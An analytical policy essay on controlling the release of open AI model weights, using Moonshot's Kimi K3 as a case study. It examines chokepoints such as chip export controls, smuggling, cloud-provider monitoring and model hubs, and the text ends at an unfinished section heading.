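# Enforcing Limits on the Release of AI Model Weights Through Chips, Clouds, Model Hubs and Payments

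## How released weights reach users, and where the path can be blocked

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone with the weights file and enough hardware to load it can run, examine and change the model. Some developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, keep the weights of their best models on servers they control and sell access over the internet. Others publish the weights for anyone to download, which is called an open-weight release. Chinese laboratories now release the strongest open-weight models.

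Researchers and small firms benefit a good deal from the release of model weights. But it also makes dangerous capabilities harder to keep out of circulation, because voluntary restraint works only if every developer keeps to it. Some proposals therefore look to control points, also called chokepoints, which are firms or components that many actors must go through and that can be used to block them. Chip makers are one example. Most of the others are intermediaries between the releaser and the user, such as cloud providers, app stores and payment processors.

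Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, passed through nearly all of these in the summer of 2026. Moonshot announced it on 16 July and published its weights on 27 July. The company's launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), describes it as the first open model to reach 2.8 trillion parameters, where each parameter is one of those learned numbers.

### What a release gives away

For the eleven days between the two dates, Kimi K3 was an ordinary commercial service. Customers could use it through Moonshot's apps or its API, the interface through which other companies' software sends requests to a model. Outside developers could not yet inspect, modify or run it themselves, as Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) pointed out. Moonshot could have tightened a filter, cut off a customer or shut down the service. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a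 Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, lists these as the powers a developer keeps while it hosts a model, and finds that the developer loses all of them once it publishes the weights. Users can then copy, alter and share the weights without the developer knowing.

Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, put the file's size at 1.56 terabytes, small enough to fit on one consumer hard drive. Moonshot uses a four-bit number format, so each parameter takes up little more than half a byte. Deleting the original does not remove copies that were already made, and the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) concludes that no method exists for rolling back all the copies of a published model. The safeguards are distributed with the file, and a user can remove them by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further at a small fraction of the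 original cost.

A developer's last real decision therefore comes before it publishes the weights. Moonshot made one in October 2026 with K3.1 Pro, a version of K3 with much more training, and published the weights in early November. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed cyberattack material from the training data. On Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws, the released model solved 81% of tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained without the cuts and 33.3% for K3. The cuts therefore prevented only about a sixth of the increase over K3, and the rest is now permanently public.

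### One release is enough

Suppose 20 developers can each build a model that most of them think should stay private, and each has a 5% chance of publishing it. The chance of at least one release is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If each developer's chance of publishing is 1%, the overall chance is still about 18%. To get it down to 5%, each developer's chance would have to be about 0.3%. Reducing the number of developers helps less than one might hope. At 5% each, the chance of at least one release is still 40% with ten developers and 23% with five.

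The calculation assumes that developers decide independently, which is plainly false. They read the same safety tests, answer to overlapping laws and watch one another. The chance of at least one release would be 5% if all 20 always made the same decision, and 100% if no two would ever release together, because their individual chances would then add up. The 5% chance assigned to each developer is the least certain input. For a company that makes its money by publishing weights, the right figure may be close to 100%. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, describes how Alibaba gives away its Qwen models to draw customers to its cloud business, and notes that Moonshot's API revenue has reportedly tripled since it released K3.

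There is also reason to expect the release to come from the developer with the worst judgement. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group of well-meaning agents, any one of whom can take a step that affects everybody. If each follows their own assessment, somebody takes the step more often than would be best, because whoever most underestimates the harm is the most likely to act. They propose a principle of conformity to discourage such solo action. A reply, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, points to their concession that the historical record does not support the principle. That seems a fair objection to conformity as a general rule, but a weaker one against a rule limited to irreversible acts.

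### The path of Kimi K3

Training a model of this size takes thousands of specialised processors. Nvidia dominates the supply, and the US government decides which of its chips may go to China. The Next Web, drawing on a Bloomberg report, wrote that Moonshot trained K3 on a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia chips that Alibaba supplied. Several sources said these were H200s. Alibaba, which is also one of Moonshot's largest investors, denied that but did not deny the arrangement. Three people told The Information that the training also used Blackwell chips, which are more advanced and which US rules are supposed to keep from Chinese firms. A person familiar with Moonshot confirmed a channel through Southeast Asia but did not say whether the company rented chips there, which is generally legal, or bought them, which would breach US rules. Nvidia and its resellers, cloud companies such as Alibaba, and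 the governments over them could have refused at this stage.

Once training ended, Moonshot had the weight file and decided who else would get it. It published through Hugging Face, an American company that runs the best-known model hub, a website where users upload and download models. Hugging Face's *Kimi-K3* (2026) was a countdown page where users could request an email alert, and with less than two days to go, 230 people were waiting. Hugging Face could have refused to host the file. Moonshot would then have needed another site, such as ModelScope, one of China's own hubs.

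Using a model takes more than having its weights. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes release, which makes a component available, from access, which also takes hardware, skill and money. Moonshot recommends running K3 on at least 64 accelerators (AI chips). At the paper's price of about $32,000 for an H200, 64 would cost about $2 million before servers and electricity. K3 could run on fewer. By the paper's estimate, running a model takes about 20% more memory than the model itself occupies, so K3 would fit on 14 H200s, at a cost of roughly $450,000. A mid-sized company can afford that, though a hobbyist cannot, and renting costs less at first.

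Most people will therefore reach K3 through an inference host, a company that runs a model on its own servers and sells access to it. On release day, Willison found seven hosts already offering K3 through OpenRouter, a marketplace for such services, most at Moonshot's own price. LMSYS, working with Moonshot and Nvidia, also had free programs ready for running the model and training it further, as announced in *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026).

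Moonshot AI kept one form of control over companies that host K3, through the licence on its weights. The licence lets anyone copy, modify and sell the weights, but a business that sells access to models, and whose group takes in more than $20 million a year, needs a separate agreement before any commercial use. The blog Interconnected called that threshold "comically low", since almost every cloud platform that sells such access is above it. The clause protects Moonshot's revenue but doesn't limit what a company does with K3 internally, and Moonshot can enforce it only against companies it can find and sue.

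Apps and payment are the last steps in the path. Moonshot offers its own app for iOS, Android and HarmonyOS, which gives Apple, Google and Huawei some control over that route. Other companies can get the weights without going through those three and build their own products on them. Payment processors handle subscriptions and API bills, but they aren't involved in downloading the weights, which is free.

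### Four tests for a control point

A refusal would matter far more at some of these steps than at others, most obviously where supply is concentrated. If a sole supplier refuses, everyone stops, but if one of seven inference hosts refuses, its customers go to the other six. The supply of advanced chips is concentrated, while K3 was available from several hosts from the first day.

A firm also has to know what it is refusing. A chip maker knows its buyer but has little idea what the chip will compute. A hub has the file and whatever description the uploader wrote, and a payment processor sees only a merchant and an amount. An inference host is much better placed, since every request runs through its machines. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, which came out of a 2024 workshop with the code-hosting company GitHub, similarly says that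 hosting services that run models on their own platforms can monitor use much as app developers do.

A firm's power to refuse depends on both engineering and law. Hugging Face can take down a page in minutes. LMSYS cannot withdraw free software that thousands of people may already have copied, and Nvidia can decline new orders more easily than it can recall products it has already sold. A firm that can refuse may have no legal duty to do so, and a government may lack the authority to impose one. Sharma doubts that an outright American ban on downloading weights would be lawful.

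The last test is how easily the releaser can replace the firm. This differs from market concentration, because a dominant supplier may still have a rival ready to take the order. K3 depended on Nvidia for training. When the K3.1 Pro weights came out, Huawei announced that its Atlas A3 and Ascend 950 systems could run them, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). The announcement is fairly good evidence that refusing Nvidia chips to hosts in China would not keep K3.1 Pro offline there. It is weak evidence that Huawei could replace Nvidia for training, which is much harder than running a finished model.

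### Production, publication and reach

People who propose control points sometimes have different goals. Some want to use controls on chips and clouds to prevent anyone outside a trusted group from producing the model. If this works, those outsiders have no weights to leak. It is also the least selective approach, because a laboratory without chips cannot train harmless models either.

Preventing publication keeps the weights private but lets the model exist. NTIA's *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*, a policy analysis from an agency of the US Commerce Department, lists possible methods: bans on wide distribution, export controls, licences for firms that receive weights, and staged release to gradually larger groups. It also acknowledges that the risks will persist whatever the United States does if other countries able to build such models do not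 restrict them too. Blocking publication is close to all or nothing, because a file refused by nineteen hubs still becomes public if a twentieth hosts it.

After a model's weights are published, hosts, app stores and payment firms can reduce its reach to varying degrees. They cannot take K3 out of circulation, but they can influence whether using it requires only a credit card or half a million dollars of hardware.

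How much that delay matters depends on who has to wait. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models how long each group waits for an adequate substitute when a developer withholds a model. The substitute might come from the group's own research, theft, a leak, a foreign release or distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. If each route produces a substitute at a constant rate, the expected wait is one divided by the sum of the rates. Commey's baseline total for sophisticated adversaries is 0.95 a year, which gives an expected wait of about 1.05 years. If five equal routes made up that total, closing one would lengthen the wait to about 1.32 years, a small gain from enforcement that is hard to carry out. Opportunists have almost no routes of their own, so a public release gives them nearly the full capability, and obstacles to casual use should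 affect them most.

The model also has ordinary defenders, such as the scattered people who maintain software, waiting longer than attackers, an uncomfortable result for advocates of restriction. The defenders' baseline rate is 0.70 a year. Commey assumed rather than measured these rates, and the model leaves out any shock that would close several routes at once, which is what a coordinated set of control points would try to produce.

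### Three kinds of releaser

A law-abiding company has a registered name, staff, a bank account and customers, and it will follow a valid order even if it disagrees. Almost any control point therefore works on it, and often a direct legal duty would be enough without one. The company can still move to another country, however, and NTIA warns that restrictions could push investment and talent towards more permissive jurisdictions.

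An anonymous uploader wants to share a leaked weight file or a published model that they have fine-tuned, perhaps to remove its refusals. Chip controls barely affect this person because they don't need to train a frontier model, and fines and licence terms do little to deter someone nobody can identify. But the uploader does need somewhere to host the file and a way for users to find it.

A laboratory whose government does not cooperate is large, visible and dependent on the whole path from chips to customers. A state that wants to stop it has no authority over it and must put pressure on the firms it deals with, while the laboratory's home government may supply substitutes. For the United States, Moonshot is close to this case. Sharma wrote that in September 2026 the Trump administration was reportedly considering an order to make US companies liable for hosting Chinese models. It was also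 considering use of the Entity List, a Commerce Department list of foreign organisations to which exports of US goods and technology need a licence. A government that does not cooperate now may do so later. Beijing was reportedly considering its own export controls on the weights of its laboratories' most advanced models.

The uploader and the shielded laboratory are both determined releasers, meaning they want the weights public and will bear cost and legal risk to release them. The laboratory also makes the uploader's work easier, because once it publishes a frontier-class model, anyone with modest resources can alter it. The K3 licence expressly allows people to fine-tune the model and distribute the result.

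## Chip supply as a limit on who can train frontier weights

Chip controls act earlier than anything else on the path Kimi K3 took, and they work on the most concentrated industry along it.

### A supply chain with few suppliers

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns onto silicon. TSMC in Taiwan uses them to make most of the world's leading-edge chips, about 90% by the usual estimate. An AI accelerator also needs high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and feeds it data, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of it. Nvidia designs accelerators and pays TSMC to manufacture them. Estimates of its share of the accelerator market in 2025 ranged from roughly 60% to 90%. The lower estimates include chips that Google and Amazon design for their own use.

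These companies are all in the United States or in countries that usually cooperate with it, and they rely on American technology, which gives the US government a legal basis for restricting sales of products made abroad. ASML has never shipped one of its extreme-ultraviolet machines to China, because the Dutch government has not licensed a sale. Chinese chipmakers use older machines that need several passes to draw the same pattern, so they get fewer working chips from each wafer. The United States also hosts 75% of the world's computing capacity, according to an estimate cited in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026).

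### How many chips a training run takes

Compute is the processing power that a training run uses, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. The standard estimate for a language model is:

compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of one. When the model reads a token, each active parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six. The count includes only active parameters, meaning those used for a given token, because most large open models send each token through a small part of the network.

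DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, documented its V3 model unusually well in December 2024. V3 has 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active for any token, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives a training compute of 6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³), or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek reported using 2.66 million chip-hours on a cluster of 2,048 Nvidia H800s, or 54 days. Each chip therefore did about 3.4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly a third of its advertised speed in 16-bit arithmetic.

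A cluster of 20,000 chips, the size reported for K3, could repeat the V3 training run in under six days at the rate DeepSeek achieved. The table applies the same rate to estimates of training compute from Epoch AI, a research group that also combines many benchmarks into one capability score.

| Model | Released | Weights | Estimated compute (FLOP) | Days on 20,000 chips | Epoch score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
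| Grok 4 | July 2025 | Closed | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 845 | 147 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Closed | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 111 | 150 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | Open | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 7 | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | Open | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 10 | 148 |

Epoch labels the compute figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative. If they are roughly right, a few thousand chips are enough to train a model like DeepSeek's, but a run on the scale of Grok 4 needs a much larger cluster. The formula covers only the final run. Laboratories use much more compute on experiments, failed attempts and reinforcement learning, so a chip shortage slows their research long before the final run begins.

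### Export rules since 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export-control office of the US Commerce Department, first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China on 7 October 2022. The rule covered chips that combined high processing power with fast links to other chips. Nvidia then sold China the H800, a chip with slower links, which DeepSeek used for its V3 model.

BIS closed that gap a year later with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, described the package as reinforcing the 2022 limits on what Beijing could buy or manufacture. From 17 November 2023, when the package took effect, exporters also needed a licence to supply any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the company itself was elsewhere.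 In December 2024 BIS extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory through *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024).

BIS issued the broadest version of these controls, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), in the last days of the Biden administration. It revised the chip controls and added a control on the weights of certain advanced closed models, but it did not restrict weights that a developer had already published. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the framework and not enforce it.

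Policy on sales to China has since changed direction several times. In April 2025 the administration stopped exports of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to fit the 2023 limits, and three months later it allowed them again, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In January 2026 BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* moved the much stronger H200 from presumed refusal to case-by-case review. The rule capped shipments to China at half the volume sold in the United States and required exporters to check their customers.

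Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told Congress in mid-July that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, according to Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*. Beijing was also holding back purchases. It approved the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, in August. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, said each company's American licence covered up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland.

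Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed products from its Hopper generation, which includes the H200, to China in its third quarter. At about $32,000 a chip, that would buy 75,000 H200s, enough for nearly four clusters of the size reported for K3. But in November the company said it was no longer shipping Hopper chips to China, according to a Bloomberg story carried by Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

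BIS tightened the rules again the same week. Exporting advanced chips to Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil now requires a licence, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*. The rule also restricts Chinese companies' remote use of chips abroad and makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to work with TSMC. BIS said the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, took this as a sign that the Commerce Department had resisted publishing it.

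Older hardware remains in use. BIS repeated in its May 2026 *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* that the headquarters rule was still in force. Hogan Lovells noted in *BIS’s new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* that the guidance did not require data centres to stop using chips they might have received without a valid licence.

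### Smuggled chips and Chinese ones

The highest recent estimate of chips that got past the controls comes from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells semiconductor industry data. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. It doesn't give a chip count, but at 1.5 to 2 kilowatts per chip, including its share of cooling and networking, 1.5 gigawatts would power between 750,000 and a million chips.

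Part of the public evidence for chip smuggling is that China records 75 times more server imports from Taiwan, by value, than Taiwan records as exports to China. Legal trade could explain some of this gap. China lists where goods were made and Taiwan lists where it sent them, so a Taiwanese server that reaches China through Malaysia appears only in China's figure, whether or not the shipment is legal. The category also includes ordinary servers, which the US does not restrict.

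The prices are better evidence. Nanos and colleagues calculate that shipments through Indonesia and Malaysia average $350,000 to $450,000 per unit, far more than an ordinary server costs. They value this trade at about $11 billion or more in 2026. That estimate excludes restricted chips that reached China by other routes, and they believe re-exports from the United States are the largest source.

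China's own production is harder to establish. In June 2025 Kessler told Congress that Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Three months later Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its best model, the Ascend 910C, in 2026. The first figure is an American official's assessment and the second is a company target, so neither shows how many chips Huawei delivered. By August 2026, however, James was reporting that Chinese designs dominated the home market. A 910C is slower than an H200 and has less memory bandwidth, so the same job takes more of them.

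Where the chips used for China's leading open models are known, they have so far mostly been Nvidia's. DeepSeek-V3 used H800s, a type Nvidia could sell to China until late 2023. The source of the chips for Moonshot's K3 is less clear. Kessler testified two days before Moonshot announced the model. If K3's chips were H200s, which Alibaba denied, and 20,000 is more than a "very small quantity", they must have been outside China or brought in without a licence.

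### Checking where a chip is

Exporters know where they send a chip but have no routine way to find out where it goes next. The Chip Security Act would require companies to verify that AI chips remain in authorised locations. The bill was still going through the US Congress in late April 2026, according to Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026).

One way to check a chip's location is to time its reply to a trusted server. The server sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends back. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply arrives within ten milliseconds, the signal travelled at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of the server. A server in Singapore could use such a reply to rule out mainland China, which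 is more than 1,000 kilometres away.

Slow networks make a chip look more distant than it is, so a slow response proves little. A fast response is good evidence that the chip is nearby, provided nobody has extracted its key. Chips already sold might need new software before they could respond, and a smuggler would keep them offline. Missing responses would still help investigators, because if 5,000 chips sold to one reseller stopped responding in the same month, BIS would know to start with that reseller.

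A location check can confirm that a chip is in Malaysia, but not whether a laboratory in Beijing is renting it or what that laboratory is training.

### Distillation

A laboratory can make up for some missing compute through distillation. It sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers, including any worked reasoning. The stronger model's owner has already spent the resources needed to find out which approaches work.

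Training a model of V3's size on ten billion tokens of another model's answers takes about 2.2 × 10²¹ FLOP by the formula, less than a thousandth of the compute for V3's original run. The developer still needs a good base model, which comes from the original run. Distillation mostly replaces later work, such as the long trial and error of reinforcement learning.

In July 2026 senior US officials accused Moonshot of using distillation to copy Fable, a model from Anthropic. According to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China*, they objected to large covert operations that used fraudulent accounts or broke American companies' terms, but not to ordinary distillation, which the president's technology adviser Michael Kratsios called vital to open innovation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman said it was too early to tell whether recent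 Chinese models had drawn on his company's systems.

In September three US security agencies extended the accusation to six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, The Next Web reported. In talks that July, Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique, Reuters reported in November. According to Reuters, an American official said Washington considered distillation the main reason that Chinese models had caught up, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

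Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July, about five weeks after Claude Fable 5 became public on about 9 June. Unless the company had earlier access, that was enough time to copy Fable in the last stages of training but not to build K3 around it. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, similarly judged K3 "somewhat distilled" in *On Kimi K3*. He thought it was further behind in pre-training, the long first run that uses most of the chips, than in later training. One would expect this pattern from a laboratory that was short of compute but had access to other companies' outputs.

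### How far open models trail

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published its first estimate of how far open models trail the frontier in cyber skills. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares open models with closed ones released earlier. GLM-5.2, an open model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well on 70 short tasks as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In simulated attacks on whole networks, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was a little under seven months older. The institute had measured gaps of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

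UK AISI puts less weight on the network result because it comes from only a few simulations. UK AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the true gap may be slightly smaller. The comparison does not show how soon open models will match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models that were unusually large advances in April 2026.

K3 improved on GLM-5.2 but remained well behind the best American models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used a simulated corporate network that takes 32 steps to break into fully. K3 reached step 17 on average, against 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. On a separate test with 41 real browser flaws, K3 never gained full control of the target, while the strongest models did so on an average of 20 flaws.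 The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation, or training on another model's outputs, may explain the weakness. This is plausible because a closed model that refuses to write attacks provides no examples of them to learn from.

Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses Epoch AI's own index to put GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, six to seven months behind the closed frontier. This later estimate does not show the gap in cyber capabilities continuing to close, but the gap may not have widened either, because the two organisations used different tests.

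Estimates of general ability vary more. Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months since January 2026, compared with three in an earlier version of its analysis. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks models can complete. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind, as Digital Watch reported in *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

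Some of this spread comes from the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, finds that open models lag by four to six months on benchmarks with public questions and by eight to ten months on those with private questions. Developers can tune a model to public questions, and sometimes train on them by accident, so the longer lag is probably more accurate.

The newest estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones are also the smallest. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open model's lag from the date a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out, and K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on 4 November. K3.1 Pro still led the open models on 3 December, and its lag had grown to 93 days because time had passed. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached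 the same scores earlier with private models, so the distance from the real frontier is greater.

### Do chip limits hold back open releases?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the case for chip limits in a July 2026 statement published by Anthropic. He argues that China makes too few chips to build stronger models than the United States without American chips. His main fear is that an authoritarian state will hold the most powerful AI, and he considers it irrelevant to that danger whether the weights are open. He says chip limits would reduce the misuse of open models only indirectly, by hampering training in places that US law does not reach. He opposes a ban on open weights. Anthropic competes with the companies these limits would hold back, which is a reason to look for other evidence.

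Chatham House, a London think tank, argues that the idea of chips as a permanent chokepoint is out of date, because smuggling weakens the controls and better algorithms let laboratories do more with the hardware they have. Its main example is DeepSeek, which built highly competitive models without the most advanced chips. But DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia chips of a type that the 2022 rule had allowed, so its success is weak evidence of what a laboratory could do without Nvidia.

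Epoch's figures for GPT-5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 offer a better test. Kimi K2.5 scored within two points of GPT-5 less than six months later, with about one eleventh of the estimated compute. Published estimates suggest that better methods cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, a laboratory with a fixed supply of chips and one eleventh of its rival's compute would take about 2.2 years (ln 11 ÷ ln 3) to catch up, more than four times as long as Moonshot took.

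The comparison is very uncertain because the GPT-5 estimate is speculative and K2.5's score could plausibly be anywhere from 145 to 155. Even so, the ordinary spread of better methods would account for less than a factor of two in six months. The rest of the difference could come from Moonshot's own engineering, from distillation, or from benchmarks that overstate its models' abilities. On this evidence, Chatham House is right that a laboratory's chip count is a poor guide to how good its models will be.

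Chips may still matter, because laboratories with more of them can use the same efficient methods, and a developer that depends on distillation has to wait for somebody else to build the stronger model first. Chatham House itself accepts that the controls have limited the compute available to Chinese companies. The DeepSeek example therefore does little to weaken Amodei's claim about who leads, though he concedes that distillation can bring Chinese models to within a few months of American ones.

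An open model becomes dangerous when it can do a particular kind of harm, even if closed models can do far worse, so the size of the lead doesn't measure the risk from open releases. If the compute needed to reach that point keeps falling, a limit on chips can only delay this. A delay of a few months may still be valuable, and UK AISI describes the gap as time for defenders to prepare. But nobody has measured how much of the present lag is due to chip controls, because there is no comparable Chinese laboratory with an unrestricted chip supply.

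An American release suggests that other causes matter too. Amazon published the weights of its Ergo model on 1 December 2026. By Raschka's measure, Ergo was 175 days behind the closed frontier, nearly three times K3.1 Pro's lag at release, although Amazon faces no export controls at home.

### Training a model and publishing it

Chip limits affect who can train a model but have no direct effect on what the trainer does with the weights. Two companies have each released one model's weights and kept another's closed while drawing on the same supply of chips. OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b on 5 August 2025 and launched GPT-5 as a closed service two days later. Alibaba published the weights of one large Qwen3 model that July and kept the larger Qwen3-Max closed in September.

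A chip shortage might even encourage laboratories to release their weights. A laboratory without enough chips to serve customers worldwide can publish its weights and let foreign hosts with chips serve them. It gives up some revenue but gains users it could not otherwise reach. This is a guess about incentives, and Moonshot had commercial reasons to publish regardless of any shortage.

The export rules don't stop a law-abiding American company from buying all the chips it can afford and publishing the weights of any model it trains. A law-abiding company in China can use only the chips its licences allow, and the licences have changed so often that it would be foolish to plan a large training run around them.

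Export rules barely affect anonymous uploaders, because fine-tuning a model of V3's size on 100 million tokens takes only about 2.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. A single H800 could do that much computation in 18 hours at DeepSeek's rate, although the model would have to be spread over several chips to fit in memory.

Chip controls seriously constrain only one of the three, the laboratory with a protective government. It needs thousands of accelerators for months, and its domestic suppliers cannot yet match Nvidia. The controls can delay and weaken its models, particularly if BIS also closes the routes through third countries. They are least useful against a laboratory that already has its chips. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro two weeks before the November rule, and restricting future shipments does not affect those weights.

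## Cloud providers as a check on training and fine-tuning

Many developers rent chips in data centres run by cloud providers. A chip maker's involvement usually ends with the sale, but a cloud provider supplies the machines, electricity and network for as long as a job runs, so it can notice a large training run in progress and stop it.

### What a provider can see

The provider has the customer's account name, payment method and the IP addresses they log in from. It knows how many chips they are renting, what type and for how long, because it bills for these. It can also measure how much power the machines draw and how much data they send to each other and to outside networks.

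A cloud provider does not normally see the customer's code, training data or weights. It would have to inspect the customer's storage or memory to read them, which contracts usually forbid and encryption can prevent. The provider also cannot tell from any measurement whether the customer plans to offer the finished model as a paid service or a free download, because the training run looks the same in both cases.

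The type of job is easier to guess. In a large training run, thousands of chips work close to full load for weeks and swap updates in regular bursts. A service that answers users' questions has busy and quiet hours, and its chips work in much smaller groups. A customer could make a training run harder to recognize by running it less efficiently, but that gets expensive on thousands of rented chips.

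The provider can also calculate an upper bound on the compute used by assuming the chips ran at their advertised speed throughout. For DeepSeek-V3, that gives about 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly three times what the run used. For a closer estimate, the provider needs to know what fraction of that speed the chips reached, which a customer who rents whole machines may not share.

### From a name to a refusal

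Most later work on the idea starts from Heim and colleagues' *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), although two of its authors had published a shorter proposal the year before. The paper gives providers four roles: securing AI systems, keeping records, verifying what customers do and enforcing the rules. Its main technical claim is that providers can work out what type of workload a customer is running and how much compute it uses from information they mostly have already, without reading anything confidential.

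The scheme begins with a know-your-customer check, a duty borrowed from banking to identify customers before serving them. Providers can easily collect a name, an address and a source of payment, but ownership is harder to establish. A small company in Singapore may be renting computing power for somebody else, and a provider that sells through a reseller may never deal with the real user.

The provider then watches for runs above a compute threshold. At the rate DeepSeek achieved, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would occupy 20,000 chips for about 17 days. Very few customers place orders that large, so a provider could identify most candidates from its order book and look closely only at those.

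When a run crosses the threshold, the provider reports the customer, the dates and the estimated compute to a government office. The office can add up reports from several providers, which matters if a customer has split a job so that no single company sees all of it.

The last step is to refuse the order or suspend the account. Suspension takes minutes, but it may only delay the customer. Training programs save their progress regularly, so a customer with a recent copy can resume elsewhere. However, they would first have to find another provider with thousands of connected chips to spare, which is much harder than finding another website to host a file.

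The scheme works less well when the provider and the developer have close ties. Google trains its models in its own data centres, so it would be reporting on itself. Alibaba would be in a similar position with Moonshot, because it has invested in the company and reportedly supplies its chips. Alibaba also answers to the Chinese government.

A provider that has not identified its customers may also be unable to cut off only some of them. In June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to *Behind the "Chinese Model Reference Line" Rumor*, the company could not determine users' nationality quickly enough, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. The order concerned access to finished models, but a cloud provider with poor records would face the same choice.

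### The American rule that never took effect

The United States came close to adopting such a scheme. In January 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to write rules for identifying foreign cloud customers, mainly to stop hackers from renting American servers under false names. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required the rules to cover AI training as well, and Commerce proposed a rule in January 2024.

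Under the proposal, American cloud providers and their foreign resellers would have had to verify the identity of foreign customers and report any who trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The Commerce Department could have restricted or banned accounts for particular people or countries. Although the duty covered only foreigners, providers would have had to ask every customer for enough information to determine who was foreign.

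The rule never got beyond a proposal. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025 but left the 2021 order in place. Commerce could still use the 2021 order to require identity checks, though the AI reporting duty came from Biden's order. *Behind the "Chinese Model Reference Line" Rumor* therefore goes a little too far in treating the revocation as the end of the policy's basis.

The reports might have revealed little about open models. Biden's order set 10²⁶ FLOP as its general threshold for reporting on large models. By Epoch AI's estimates, training Grok 4 took five times that, but Kimi K2.5 took about a seventeenth of it and DeepSeek-V3.2 about a twenty-fourth. Both would also have fallen below a threshold of 10²⁵. Two of the strongest open models of last winter would therefore have gone unreported even if their developers had trained them on American clouds.

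### Renting restricted chips abroad

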